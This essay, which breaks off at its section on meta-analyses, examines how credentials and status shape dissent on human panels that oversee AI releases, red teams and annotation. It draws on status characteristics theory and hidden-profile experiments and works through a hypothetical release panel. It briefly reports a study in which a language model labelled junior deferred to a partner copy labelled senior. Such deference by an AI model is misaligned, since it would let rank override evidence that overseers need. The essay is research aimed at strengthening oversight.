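# Expertise Cues and Dissent on Human Oversight Panels for AI

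## What oversight panels do and where dissent can be lost

An oversight panel is a group of people who jointly judge the safety or quality of an AI system or its outputs. Companies that build AI models use such panels to decide whether a new model is safe to release, to look for its failures, and to settle what counts as a harmful answer when reviewers disagree. These judgements can matter a great deal. Mills reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).

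One reason to use a panel is that no single reviewer can cover everything a modern model does. A chemist can judge its answers about toxins but will probably miss a slur in Tagalog. An expertise cue is anything that signals a member's competence to the others, such as a title, a degree, seniority, an employer's name or a confident manner. These cues help a panel decide whom to believe on subjects that most members cannot check. They can also lead it to pass over a minority concern, which is a doubt, fact or judgement that one or a few members hold against the panel's leading view. As in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), "minority" here refers to numbers and opinion, not to sex or ethnicity.

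### Three kinds of panel

A safety review board judges whether a company should release a model and under what conditions. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, treat the release decision as one of the most important points at which a board can reduce risk. In their view, how much the board reduces risk at that point depends on its members' expertise, its resources and whether its decisions bind the company.

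OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such board in detail, though OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the document (Constantin, August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under the 2025 text, the chief executive or a designate appoints the members and chair of a Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group receives two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests and any observations that should affect how the group interprets them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, how well those protections work and what risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, further testing of the safeguards, or changes to the safeguards or the conditions of release. The chief executive or designate makes the final decision and can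 do so without the group's participation, but the board of directors can reverse it. Under a policy that Anthropic has since changed, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided on deployment, then informed the directors before going ahead.

Credentials are hard to miss on a board like this. The members work for one company and know each other's rank. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, also allows outsiders to advise the group, and they are invited for their expertise.

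A red team looks for failures by attacking the system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Participants range from lay people and crowd workers to licensed professionals and security practitioners. They receive access to a model, instructions and a limit on time or queries, and they work for anywhere from thirty minutes to two weeks. They return free-form reports in some exercises and completed templates in others.

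Who sees whose credentials depends on the format. Participants meet at in-person events but may never meet if they complete small online tasks at different hours. Some exercises also split prompting, judging and reporting into separate roles, so the person who finds a failure may not be the one who describes it to the developer.

The people doing this work can be quite junior. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, including in-house and outsourced testers, engineers, product managers and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience. This small sample, recruited through social networks and personal referral, cannot represent the whole occupation, but the study does show that people can find failures without holding a high rank.

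Annotator adjudication is a humbler business. Annotators label examples, for instance by marking a model's answer as safe or unsafe, and adjudication is the step that turns their conflicting labels or severity ratings into one final decision. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, used several forms of it to check a test set for AI tutors:

- Six undergraduates, two per subject, checked that each item was scientifically sound and realistic. Every item received two independent labels, and the annotators settled conflicts by discussion.
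- Three doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether items showed the teaching risk that they were meant to show. A second expert reviewed a 30% sample.
- Twenty-four crowd workers labelled items too, and a three-way majority vote settled their conflicts.
- A senior researcher in the learning sciences settled conflicts between these stages.

When annotators label independently and then a vote is taken, they don't need to know who the others are. In a discussion between two students, each brings in what they know about the other, and when a senior researcher rules on a conflict, everyone can see that person's title.

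Hazra and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which equals 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Agreement fell from 0.82 for the undergraduates to 0.74 for the doctoral students and 0.69 for the crowd workers. The paper plausibly attributes the decline to a shift from factual checks to subjective judgements and then to non-experts. But the task and the annotators changed together, so the figures cannot show how much of the decline came from harder questions and how much from less skilled annotators. This matters for adjudication because a lone dissenting label may be a mistake or the only correct reading.

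The same protocol also shows the difference between expertise and its cues. The undergraduates had to score at least 80% on a ten-item qualification test, a small but direct sample of the skill they needed. A doctorate or a job title is a cue, and is weaker evidence of skill at any particular task. It may be an excellent guide to someone's grasp of teaching theory without indicating whether that person noticed an error in a particular item.

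### A five-member release panel

Consider an invented panel that must recommend either releasing a model or delaying it. The facts are as follows.

- The panel has five members, and each knows the others' titles and seniority.
- One member is a recognised expert in safety testing.
- Three members are experienced staff without that reputation.
- One member is junior.
- All five have read a summary in which the model passes its safety tests overall, and the leading view is to release.
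- The junior member alone knows that one safety test failed in one language. The summary does not break the results down by language.

The junior member knows a fact that the expert doesn't, but is no better a judge of safety and may well be a worse one. If the failure really is a good reason to delay, the case is a small example of what psychologists call a hidden profile, a decision in which the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option and only the pooled private facts reveal the right one.

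### Five stages at which a concern can disappear

The failed test is useful only if someone notices it and raises it, others take it up, it affects the decision, and it appears in the record afterwards.

When no one on a panel notices a problem, the discussion shows no sign of it, because nobody is withholding anything. If no one had looked at the results by language, the panel would have approved the model in good faith. Red teams seem especially prone to this. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, most employees who do red teaming have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. Ren and colleagues found that subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after deployment. Changing who attends the meetings might fix this, but changing how they are run will not.

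Dissent fails at the voicing stage when a member knows something and keeps quiet. In an example from Schuett and colleagues, an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Most cases are surely milder. *Power, Status, and Learning in Organizations* (Bunderson and Reagans, 2010) reviews a study by Nembhard and Edmondson of neonatal intensive care units, where nurses and respiratory therapists felt less safe taking interpersonal risks than physicians did and took less part in efforts to learn and improve. People also sometimes withhold information because being the only one who knows it gives them power.

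Bunderson and Reagans distinguish power, which is control over resources that others need or value, from status, which is prestige and esteem. The two tend to go together, and their review treats them jointly, but it helps to distinguish them on a panel. The expert in the example has status but may have no say over anyone's pay or promotion. A chair who makes the final decision has power even if the members think little of the chair's judgement. Hiding names during a discussion could weaken the effect of the expert's reputation, but the chair would still make the final decision.

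A panel can also hear a member's concern and fail to pursue it. In the example, the junior member mentions the failed test, someone says it was probably a translation problem, and nobody asks to see the result. Bunderson and Reagans conclude from past research that groups often overlook contributions from members with less power, even when those contributions could matter to the group's performance. In Bunderson's own studies of management and manufacturing teams with unevenly distributed power, members' experience had little bearing on their influence. Members had more influence when they resembled the powerful members in gender, ethnicity or professional background.

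Sometimes a panel discusses a concern properly, but the decision procedure then discards it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the advisory group's chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. Majority voting among annotators has a similar effect, because two careless labels outvote one careful label, however good the reason behind it.

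Dissent can also be lost at the last stage, when the panel records its decision. If the record contains only the outcome, a later reader cannot tell whether a release was unanimous or a member opposed it to the end, just as a majority label does not show whether the vote was three to nil or two to one. OpenAI undertook in 2025 to document the advisory group's decision and reasoning, but the commitment does not mention members who disagreed. Its 2026 governance framework adds that the written justification for accepting a model's risk should include foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The junior member's failed test would fit there. A fuller remedy is a minority report, a written statement of dissent sent with the panel's decision to whoever acts on it.

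Studies of group judgement measure different points along this path, and their results are easy to confuse. Some experiments measure voicing by counting how often members mention a fact, while others measure uptake by counting how often other members repeat or question it. Experiments that score only the final choice cannot show where a missing fact was lost. A panel design may improve one measure without changing the next. For example, an anonymous message could tell the panel about the failed test without persuading anyone to look at it.

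More dissent is not a goal in itself, and a panel that measured its success by the number of objections would encourage weak ones. Suppose the five members examine the failure and find that the company will not offer the model in that language until it has passed a new test. They recommend release elsewhere and write down why. The concern has made it through every stage, and the panel has rightly rejected it as a reason for a general delay. Objections also take time and can delay models that are in fact safe. OpenAI asked its advisory group to keep further measures as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing risk.

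Silence also needs careful interpretation. The expert might honestly persuade the junior member to support release by showing that the test was faulty and that the model passed a corrected version. But a junior member who still thinks the model is unsafe and says nothing casts the same vote. The minutes would show five in favour either way, and only a record of what each member believed before and after the discussion could distinguish the two cases.

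### Two sources of conformity

Conformity means moving one's stated view towards other people's. It has two sources, and both can act on the same person at the same meeting.

One reason panel members may drop an objection is that others seem better informed. If four colleagues see no problem, that is some evidence that there is none. The junior member may reason that an expert in safety testing must already know about the failed language and have accounted for it. This influence can change what people believe as well as what they say, so it can persist when they answer in private. It misleads when the colleagues know less than they appear to. Here, the other four members all read the same summary, so their agreement adds little to what it already contained.

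The other source is that disagreement has social consequences, so dissenters keep their doubts but hide them. Lee and colleagues call this outward agreement compliance, and note that it can come from rank as much as from numbers, as when one junior member deliberates with several senior colleagues. The danger is often real, because people with less power depend on others for budgets, information and approval. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter of October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. But people may be afraid to speak even without a threat. In their review, Bunderson and Reagans cite an experiment by Drea and Wallen in which rhesus monkeys that had learned a colour task were less likely to show what they knew in a group with higher-ranking animals, although aggression was rare. It is unclear how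 far this applies to human meetings, but the human studies in the same review also link low power to inhibited behaviour.

The two sources need different remedies. If the junior member still believes that the failed test matters, a safer way to speak up may bring out the concern. If the expert's confidence has already removed the doubt, a safer channel will not help much, because the junior member no longer sees anything to report.

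## How a credential turns into influence

Panel members form views of each other's competence before anyone has shown any. Status characteristics theory, from the sociology of small groups, seeks to explain how they do this and what follows from it. The theory began with studies, collected by Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1965) in *Status Characteristics and Expectation States*, in which rank from outside a group determined who had influence inside it, even when the task had nothing to do with rank. In one study, Torrance asked three-man air crews to make up a story about an ambiguous picture. Pilots had the most influence on the story and gunners the least, although the task didn't require flying skill. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, a 1977 book by Berger, Fisek, Norman and Zelditch, later gave the theory its mathematical form.

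### From title to deference

A status characteristic is a trait that people value more in some forms than in others and that leads them to expect better or worse performance. It is specific if they expect it to affect performance at one skill, as with a chess champion, and diffuse if they expect it to affect performance on most tasks. In the five-member release panel described earlier, the expert's reputation in safety testing is specific and seniority is diffuse. A doctorate can be both, since colleagues may take it as a sign of general cleverness as well as knowledge of one field.

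Walker, Webster and Bianchi (2011), in *Testing the spread of status value theory*, describe the process in five steps:

1. Members notice the status characteristics on which they differ, along with any that they already think matter to the task.
2. They treat each of these traits as relevant unless they know that it isn't.
3. They carry on until they have some expectation of how well each member will do. If a new member joins, they go through the same process again.
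4. They combine everything they know about a person's status into one overall expectation.
5. The difference between two members' overall expectations then shapes who speaks, whose ideas the group rates highly and who gives way.

Berger and colleagues called the second step the burden of proof. Seniority can give staff influence on the release panel even if nobody believes senior staff are better at reading test results, as long as nobody has established that they aren't. The exception is a trait that people already know is unrelated to the task. If a dean and a first-year student joined a basketball game, the dean's title would not make the other players pass to the dean more often.

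The same two titles do matter in a committee discussion, as Zander and Cohen showed in an experiment that Berger and colleagues describe. Students acted as a university committee deciding how to spend a gift. The experimenters told everyone except the two people concerned that one participant was a dean and another a freshman. After ten minutes, the supposed dean reported more interest and agreement from the group than the supposed freshman did. Since neither knew about the labels, the difference must have started with how the others treated them.

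Status also affects people's opinion of their own ideas. According to Berger and colleagues, a group member who expects to do worse than a colleague will give the colleague more room to speak, offer fewer ideas, think less of their own ideas and yield more often. The member does this because they want the group to get the right answer. A junior member, for example, can defer without being afraid, because they trust that the expert has already accounted for the failed test.

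Members can also claim status out loud, for instance by mentioning how many models they have evaluated. Webster, Whitmeyer and Rashotte, in *Status claims, performance expectations, and inequality in groups* (2004), tested whether listeners add such claims to what they already know about the speaker, and give them more weight when the speaker already has high status. If so, "I've run a lot of these tests" would carry less weight from the junior member than from the expert, even if it were equally true of both.

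### Do oversight panels fit the theory?

The theory applies to groups that meet two main conditions, which sociologists call scope conditions. The members must be trying to find a right or best answer (task focus), and they must think it proper to consider everyone's contributions, even if they reject some (collective orientation).

A safety review board that issues a joint recommendation should usually meet both conditions. It may not if a member mainly wants the model to launch on schedule, because that person is pursuing a different goal, and colleagues who give way may be responding to power more than to expected competence. Red-team testers who compete for individual prizes have little reason to consider each other's ideas, but a meeting to rank the failures they found is a collective task. The theory fits annotators who settle a conflict by discussion well, but not those who label alone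 and never see each other's answers.

Walker and colleagues point out, however, that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary for status effects, which researchers have also found where people had mixed motives or were judging application files. A reviewer who reads red-team reports alone, with each author's job title at the top, might well show the same bias.

### The standard experiment

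Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory design, in which a participant learns that a partner disagrees and must decide whether to change their answer. Walker and colleagues ran a typical version, except that they made up the status characteristic.

The experimenters recruited 120 women aged 18 to 20, placed them in separate rooms and showed them pairs of abstract paintings. They then told each participant that her preferences made her an "S2" or a "Q2", and that her partner was the other type. Neither label had any meaning. Some participants then heard that previous S2s had done well at a problem-solving exercise and Q2s badly. Others heard that S2s tended to earn advanced degrees, prestigious jobs and high salaries.

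In the main task that followed, the participant saw two patterns of black and white rectangles on each of 25 trials and chose the one with more white. She then saw her partner's choice, looked at the patterns again and made a final decision. The experimenters set the partner's displayed choice to disagree with hers on 23 trials. They recorded how often she stuck to her own answer.

The researchers dropped 19 participants, mostly because these participants had not treated the task as a joint one. Of the rest, the S2s kept their own answer in 73% of disagreements after the problem-solving story and 68% after the story about degrees and salaries. The Q2s did so in 56% after either story. Participants acted on the difference between the two groups more readily than they endorsed it. On a seven-point scale of competence, they thought most people would give S2s 5.7 and Q2s 3.9, but they themselves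 gave 5.2 and 4.7.

Even a trivial distinction can therefore become an expertise cue if people connect it to success. The name of an employer or an internal team could become one. Walker and colleagues repeat an older example, the office bathroom key, which carries prestige only if the company reserves it for executives. Early access to unreleased models could work the same way. The pattern also appears in language models. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted the design for two copies of one small model. The copy labelled "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's answer in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the "senior expert".

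### The formula, with an example

The theory predicts behaviour in this experiment with a simple equation:

P(S) = m + q(eₚ − eₒ)

- P(S) is the probability that a person stays with their own answer when the other person disagrees.
- The letters p and o stand for the person and the other.
- eₚ is how well people expect the person to perform, given all the status information in play, and eₒ is the same for the other.
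- eₚ − eₒ is the person's expectation advantage, which is negative for whoever has lower status.
- m is the baseline tendency to reject influence. It equals P(S) when neither has an advantage. Walker and colleagues report that it is higher for college students than for high school students, and higher still for military officers.
- q measures how strongly expectations affect behaviour. It is higher when people care more about getting the task right.

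Urging an oversight panel to take its job seriously could therefore backfire by making members defer more to credentials.

Walker and colleagues estimated m at 0.63 and q at 0.20 from their own results. The equation then gave 0.706 for S2s and 0.557 for Q2s, and its predictions were within about two percentage points of the observed results in every condition. The fit is good, but fitting two numbers to four results is not a very demanding test.

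To find eₚ and eₒ, the theory assigns each trait a weight between 0 and 1, written f. The more directly a trait bears on the task, the larger its weight. Two traits that point the same way combine as follows:

f(i ∪ j) = f(i) + f(j) − f(i)f(j)

Because the formula ends in a product, a second credential adds less than it would alone. The formula totals the traits that count for a person separately from those that count against them, then adds the two totals to get the overall expectation.

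Suppose that the junior member of the release panel disagrees with the expert. They differ in seniority, to which we can give a weight of 0.2. This is close to the value that Walker and colleagues' predictions imply for a single diffuse trait. They also differ in their reputation for safety testing, which bears more directly on the question, so an invented weight of 0.4 seems reasonable. Together the traits come to:

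0.2 + 0.4 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.52

The expert has the favoured state of both traits and scores +0.52, while the junior member scores −0.52. The junior member's expectation advantage is therefore −1.04. With m at 0.63 and q at 0.10, which are typical values across many experiments, the results are:

- Junior member: 0.63 + 0.10 × (−1.04) = 0.526
- Expert: 0.63 + 0.10 × 1.04 = 0.734

The junior member would hold firm in about 53% of disagreements and the expert in about 73%. If q were 0.20, as Walker and colleagues found, these figures would be 42% and 84%.

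No term in the equation depends on who is right or what evidence they have. The junior member's figure is the same whether the failed test is decisive or a mistake. Yielding to an expert can still be sensible for the panel when the expert is right more often. But here the junior member knows something the expert doesn't, and neither member's title reflects this.

### How the setting changes the numbers

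The size of these effects depends on how people communicate. Kalkhoff and Thye (2006), in *Expectation States Theory and Research*, pooled 26 experiments and found that supposedly unimportant procedural details, including the use of video or computers, changed the results. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009) updated the analysis in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, which lists estimates of m and q for 28 experiments. They analysed 24 of these, leaving out three with no reported number of excluded participants and one in which half the participants were excluded.

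Across all 28 experiments, m averages 0.63 and q averages 0.10. Individual experiments range from 0.50 to 0.79 for m and from about 0.01 to 0.22 for q. The table below gives simple averages for each of the three laboratory settings and the results of applying them to the disagreement between the junior member and the expert.

| Setting | Experiments | Average m | Average q | Junior member holds firm | Expert holds firm |
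|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger's original set-up | 18 | 0.660 | 0.096 | 56% | 76% |
| Participants introduced by closed-circuit television | 6 | 0.610 | 0.147 | 46% | 76% |
| Computer program developed by Foschi and colleagues | 4 | 0.534 | 0.046 | 49% | 58% |

Thye and Kalkhoff's regression, which also controls for sample size, number of trials and exclusion rate, found effects in the same directions. Compared with the original set-up, the computer program lowered m by about 0.13 and q by about 0.05. Video lowered m by about 0.04 and raised q by about 0.04.

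A lower q would help a panel that works in writing, because a partner's credentials would count for less. The gap between the expert and the junior member falls from about 20 percentage points to about 10. But a lower m means people give up their answers more readily whoever disagrees with them, which is a problem for anyone with a minority concern. In this example, the lower m affects the junior member more than the lower q does, so the junior member holds firm less often on the computer than in the original setting. Moving a discussion to text might therefore make the panel more equal and still lose more dissent. A panel that does so could ask members to record their reasons before they read anyone else's.

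This comparison supports only tentative conclusions. The four computer experiments all date from 1996 or later, while every experiment in the original setting dates from 1992 or earlier. Three of the four came from Foschi's own group and dealt with gender, whose effect on status may have weakened over those decades. The date or the trait could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of computers. Participants in these experiments also didn't exchange written arguments. Thye and Kalkhoff left out a study by Troyer in which people read their instructions on a screen, because its set-up was a hybrid.

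Experiments in the analysis that excluded more participants had a lower m, perhaps because the people they removed, such as those who doubted the story about their partner, were harder to influence. A real panel keeps its sceptics, so laboratory figures may overstate how readily its members would yield. In an experiment by Foschi that Thye and Kalkhoff could not include in the analysis, q was around 0.30, three times the typical value, when participants had little accountability. This is one study, but it gives some reason to make panel members answer for their individual judgements.

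### Beyond two people and a screen

The standard experiment leaves out nearly everything that happens in a meeting. The participants never argue, so the junior member could not show anyone the failed test. There are only two people, so nobody else can take the junior member's side. The partner's answers are made up, so the experiment measures deference but not whether it leads to better decisions.

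Barnum and Markovsky, in *Current Research in Social Psychology*, cite two earlier studies in which status and shared group membership jointly affected influence. On a release panel, for example, an engineer might believe a fellow engineer over a better-qualified outsider. Clark (2015), in *How Cohesion Motivation in Task Groups Affects Status and Influence*, proposes that people who expect to work together for a long time will treat each other more equally than people in a one-off group. If so, status effects would be less of a problem on a standing review board than on a red team that meets for an afternoon.

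Juries are a useful check because more people take part and they talk for longer. In the 1950s, Strodtbeck and his colleagues on the Chicago Jury Project drew people from the jury rolls and had them deliberate on realistic mock cases. Men and people in higher-status occupations participated more, had more influence and were more likely to become foreman. Berger and colleagues doubted that these jurors, except possibly the lawyers, were especially skilled at weighing evidence. They thought it more likely that the other jurors had inferred general reasoning ability from a person's sex and job. However, *Jury Research in America*, an early review of the field, reports that follow-up studies using a criminal case disagreed about whether men and women participated differently.

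In *Representation through Participation*, Cornwell and Hans (2011) studied 2,189 jurors from 302 real criminal juries in four American jurisdictions. After each trial, jurors rated their own participation from 1 to 7. Those with no more than a high school education rated themselves about 0.23 points lower than those with postgraduate education, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between jurors with the lowest and highest incomes was similar, though the evidence for it was weaker. Men and women did not differ overall. Black jurors reported about 0.4 points more participation than white jurors, the opposite of what Cornwell and Hans had expected from earlier research on small groups.

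These effects are modest and rest on jurors' self-reports. About 85% of jurors chose one of the top three ratings, and two people who spoke equally often might have rated themselves differently. Speaking is also different from influence. Still, the results suggest that the class differences of the 1950s had shrunk without disappearing. Such differences may be larger on an oversight panel, because its members know each other's ranks and will work together again the next day, while jurors are strangers whom courts often instruct to participate equally.

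Berger and colleagues describe Caudill's study of 63 consecutive staff conferences on a small psychiatric ward. The head of the hospital spoke most, followed by the chief resident, the other residents and then the nurses. Even the quietest resident spoke more than the nursing supervisor, and the order barely changed over the series. Senior staff gave higher ratings for clinical competence to the residents who spoke more.

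The senior staff had watched these residents talk and may have rated the talkative ones more highly for that reason, so their ratings don't establish that the hierarchy even partly tracked skill. *Status in Experimentally Produced Groups* (Sherif, White and Harvey, 1955) found that each person's standing in a group influenced the other members' estimates of their performance on an unstructured task. A company that checks its experts' competence by asking their colleagues could also mistake talkativeness or standing for skill.

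### Adding contrary information

Since members combine all the status information they have, a panel can reduce an unwanted credential effect by giving them more of it. Suppose the junior member is fluent in the language the model failed in, the expert isn't, and the chair tells everyone this at the start. If fluency also has a weight of 0.4, the junior member's expectation rises from −0.52 to −0.12 and the expert's falls from +0.52 to +0.12. With typical values of m and q, the junior member would then hold firm in about 61% of disagreements instead of 53%, and the expert in about 65% instead of 73%.

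The chair could instead tell the panel that seniority has no bearing on the question. Even if everyone believed this, it would have little effect because the expert's reputation would still count. The junior member would hold firm in 55% of disagreements. Hiding both credentials would raise this to 63%, the baseline for equals, as long as nobody guessed who was speaking.

Walker and colleagues report that researchers have used the theory to reduce or eliminate unwanted status effects in many settings, and cite a large programme by Cohen and Lotan in mixed-ability classrooms. It is less clear whether contrary information can remove a trait's status altogether. Walker and colleagues suggest that linking a favoured label to failures might do so, but their experiments tested only how labels gain status.

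The method requires someone to collect accurate information. A short qualification test like the one the *SAFETUTORS* annotators took would be better evidence than a chair's impression. Colleagues who learn that the junior member is fluent in one language may also start to defer to that member on matters where the member knows no more than they do.

Telling the panel about its members' skills does not help if the junior member has no special skill and was simply the one who opened the file with the results by language. In that case the chair would do better to put the file on the agenda.

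## Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

A panel of members with equal rank could still overlook the failed test. Groups tend to discuss shared information, which every member knew before the discussion, and neglect unshared information, which only one member knew. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the shared information points to the wrong option.

### The original experiment

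Stasser and Titus ran the first hidden-profile task in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as a hobby or a position on dormitory visiting hours, which a separate sample of people had rated in advance. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, four neutral and four negative. Candidates B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative, so A was the best choice.

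In 18 groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read only ten attributes per candidate, eight that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. The experimenters divided the facts to make A look bad. Each member saw all four of A's faults but only two of A's eight strengths, and each saw a different two. Some of these groups also got facts that made B look good, to create a consensus for the wrong candidate. In the rest, the facts favoured B for two members and C for the other two.

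The students stated a preference in private, handed back their sheets and then discussed the candidates from memory. The experimenters had warned them that other members might know things they didn't. If each member had mentioned two facts about A, the group would have had all eight of A's strengths.

| What members read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 83% of 18 |
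| Divided facts, favouring B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Divided facts, favouring B or C | 21% | 12% of 17 |

Across both kinds of divided group, 18% chose A. Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. Where the facts favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. After the discussion, members of the divided groups remembered more of the winner's strengths, most of which they had all read already. They did not remember more of the winner's faults, which they could have learned from each other.

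Discussion seems to have had little effect on which candidate the groups chose. Across all conditions, 31 groups began with at least three of the four members behind one candidate, and that candidate won in 30. Only seven divided groups chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

### A hidden profile for the release panel

To make the release panel example a full hidden profile, suppose the summary contains three reasons to release the model and each member also knows one reason to delay.

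| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes its safety tests overall | Release | All five |
| The previous model caused no serious incidents | Release | All five |
| The company's filters blocked nearly every test attack | Release | All five |
| One safety test failed in one language | Delay | Junior member |
| The filter tests used only short conversations | Delay | Expert |
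| The company never offered the previous model in that language | Delay | Staff member A |
| Nobody on the incident team reads that language | Delay | Staff member B |
| A large customer will use the model in that language from the first day | Delay | Staff member C |

Each member sees three reasons to release and one to delay, while the panel together has three reasons to release and five to delay. If all the facts count equally, every member can therefore arrive in favour of release after weighing the evidence honestly. Several of the private facts also matter more in combination. For instance, the previous model's clean record is less reassuring once the panel learns that nobody could use that model in the language concerned.

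Some uneven distributions of facts are less dangerous than this one. If the summary had included four of the five reasons to delay, every member would have arrived leaning towards delay, and the panel could have reached the right answer without hearing the fifth.

### The odds that a fact comes up

Part of the problem is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each member who knows a fact has the same probability, p, of mentioning it, whatever the others do. The fact stays out of the discussion only if all n people who know it fail to mention it, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it comes up is therefore:

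1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.3, a fact known to all five members comes up 83% of the time, and a fact known to only one member 30%. On average, the release panel would hear 2.5 of its three reasons to release but only 1.5 of its five reasons to delay. The reasons to delay would outnumber the reasons to release in about 11% of meetings and equal them in another 21%. The panel would hear equal numbers of each on average if p were about 0.59.

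This happens even when nobody is timid or defers to an expert, but status makes it worse. Suppose low rank halves the junior member's chance of mentioning any particular fact, to 15%. The panel's chance of hearing a particular fact from the summary drops only from 83% to 80%, because four other people can still bring it up, but its chance of hearing about the failed test drops from 30% to 15%.

Enlarging the panel doesn't help if the new members have read only the summary. With ten members, a fact from the summary would come up 97% of the time, but the failed test would still come up only 30% of the time. New members may also bring facts that only they know. Tausczik and Huang gave a hidden-profile task to online groups of 4 to 32 people and found that larger groups tended to share more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings. People in medium-sized groups did best.

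The formula is a simplification, because people don't decide what to say independently of one another or of their own opinions. In Stasser and Titus's account, members are more likely to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, because such facts come to mind more easily and people expect each other to argue for their own side. Since everyone on the release panel arrives in favour of release, p would probably be lower for reasons to delay than for reasons to release.

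### When the group hears a fact and ignores it

A group may fail a hidden profile task because it never heard the private facts, because it heard them once and did not discuss them further, or because it considered them and found them unconvincing.

There is good evidence that groups make worse decisions when they leave unshared facts out of the discussion. In an experiment in Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

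A private fact that does come up is still at a disadvantage because nobody else can vouch for it. When someone repeats a line from the summary, the others can confirm that they read it too. Psychologists call this social validation, and it makes a fact seem more accurate and relevant. It may also encourage the group to keep returning to that fact. If the junior member mentions the failed test, the others can only say that they hadn't heard about it. Their caution is reasonable, since a claim with one witness is more likely to be a mistake than a claim with five, but it makes the panel less receptive to the facts it lacks.

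Members may also discount a fact because it contradicts what they already think. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, replaced live discussion with a transcript in which the speakers exchanged every fact. Participants read partial information about some job candidates before reading the transcript. Most participants whose initial information was misleading still failed to pick the best candidate. They had judged the facts that supported their first preference to be of higher quality than the facts against it.

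The transcript left some doubt about the cause, because its speakers confirmed each other's shared facts. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, therefore separated the influence of this social validation from that of participants' first preferences. Some participants first read information that favoured candidate C, then a transcript whose speakers confirmed facts favouring candidate B. Of these participants, 58% stayed with C and only 19% moved to B, although the full set of facts favoured A. When the confirmed facts supported participants' first preference, 58% again kept it. Each condition had only about 25 people, but social validation was evidently not necessary for participants to keep their first preference.

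In a second experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues dispensed with the transcript and used plain lists of facts about three applicants for a professorship:

- Sixteen people read one misleading list, stated a preference and then received two more lists that completed the picture. Only 25% chose the best applicant.
- Eighteen people received the same three lists all at once and stated no preference beforehand. Of these, 78% chose correctly.
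- Fifteen groups of three divided the lists between them and had to exchange the facts by talking. One group (7%) succeeded.

The people in the first two conditions had identical information and nobody to please. Forming an opinion too early seems to have been enough to mislead most of them. One explanation is that people examine evidence more closely when it contradicts their beliefs, and so find more wrong with it. They may do this without wanting to protect their opinion. A panel member who favours release might ask whether a bad translation caused the failed test, but not whether one caused any of the passes.

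Faulmüller and colleagues also calculated how groups would do if this bias were their only handicap. If each of three members had a 25% chance of recognising the best applicant, a majority would do so in 16% of groups. If a single correct member could always persuade the other two, 58% of groups would succeed (1 − 0.75³). So even groups that shared every fact and always followed the member who was right would fail about 42% of the time. The real groups did far worse than 58%. Missing facts and majority pressure could explain much of the gap, but 15 groups are too few to tell how much each contributed.

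Being in the majority can strengthen the bias. *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation* (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt) found that majority members were especially prone to favour evidence that fitted their preference when the evidence was unshared. Learning other people's preferences early can also lead to worse group decisions. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of face-to-face groups solved a hidden profile if they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% if they exchanged preferences first.

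Facts that fit a listener's preference can even act as an expertise cue. Nicholson and colleagues describe another experiment, by Mojzisch and others, in which participants exchanged information with a fictitious partner. People who received feedback that fitted their preference rated themselves and the partner as more competent. The junior member could therefore lose standing by mentioning the failed test, even if everyone is civil.

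### What the meta-analyses found

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, confirm that groups favour shared information. They disagree somewhat about how strongly.

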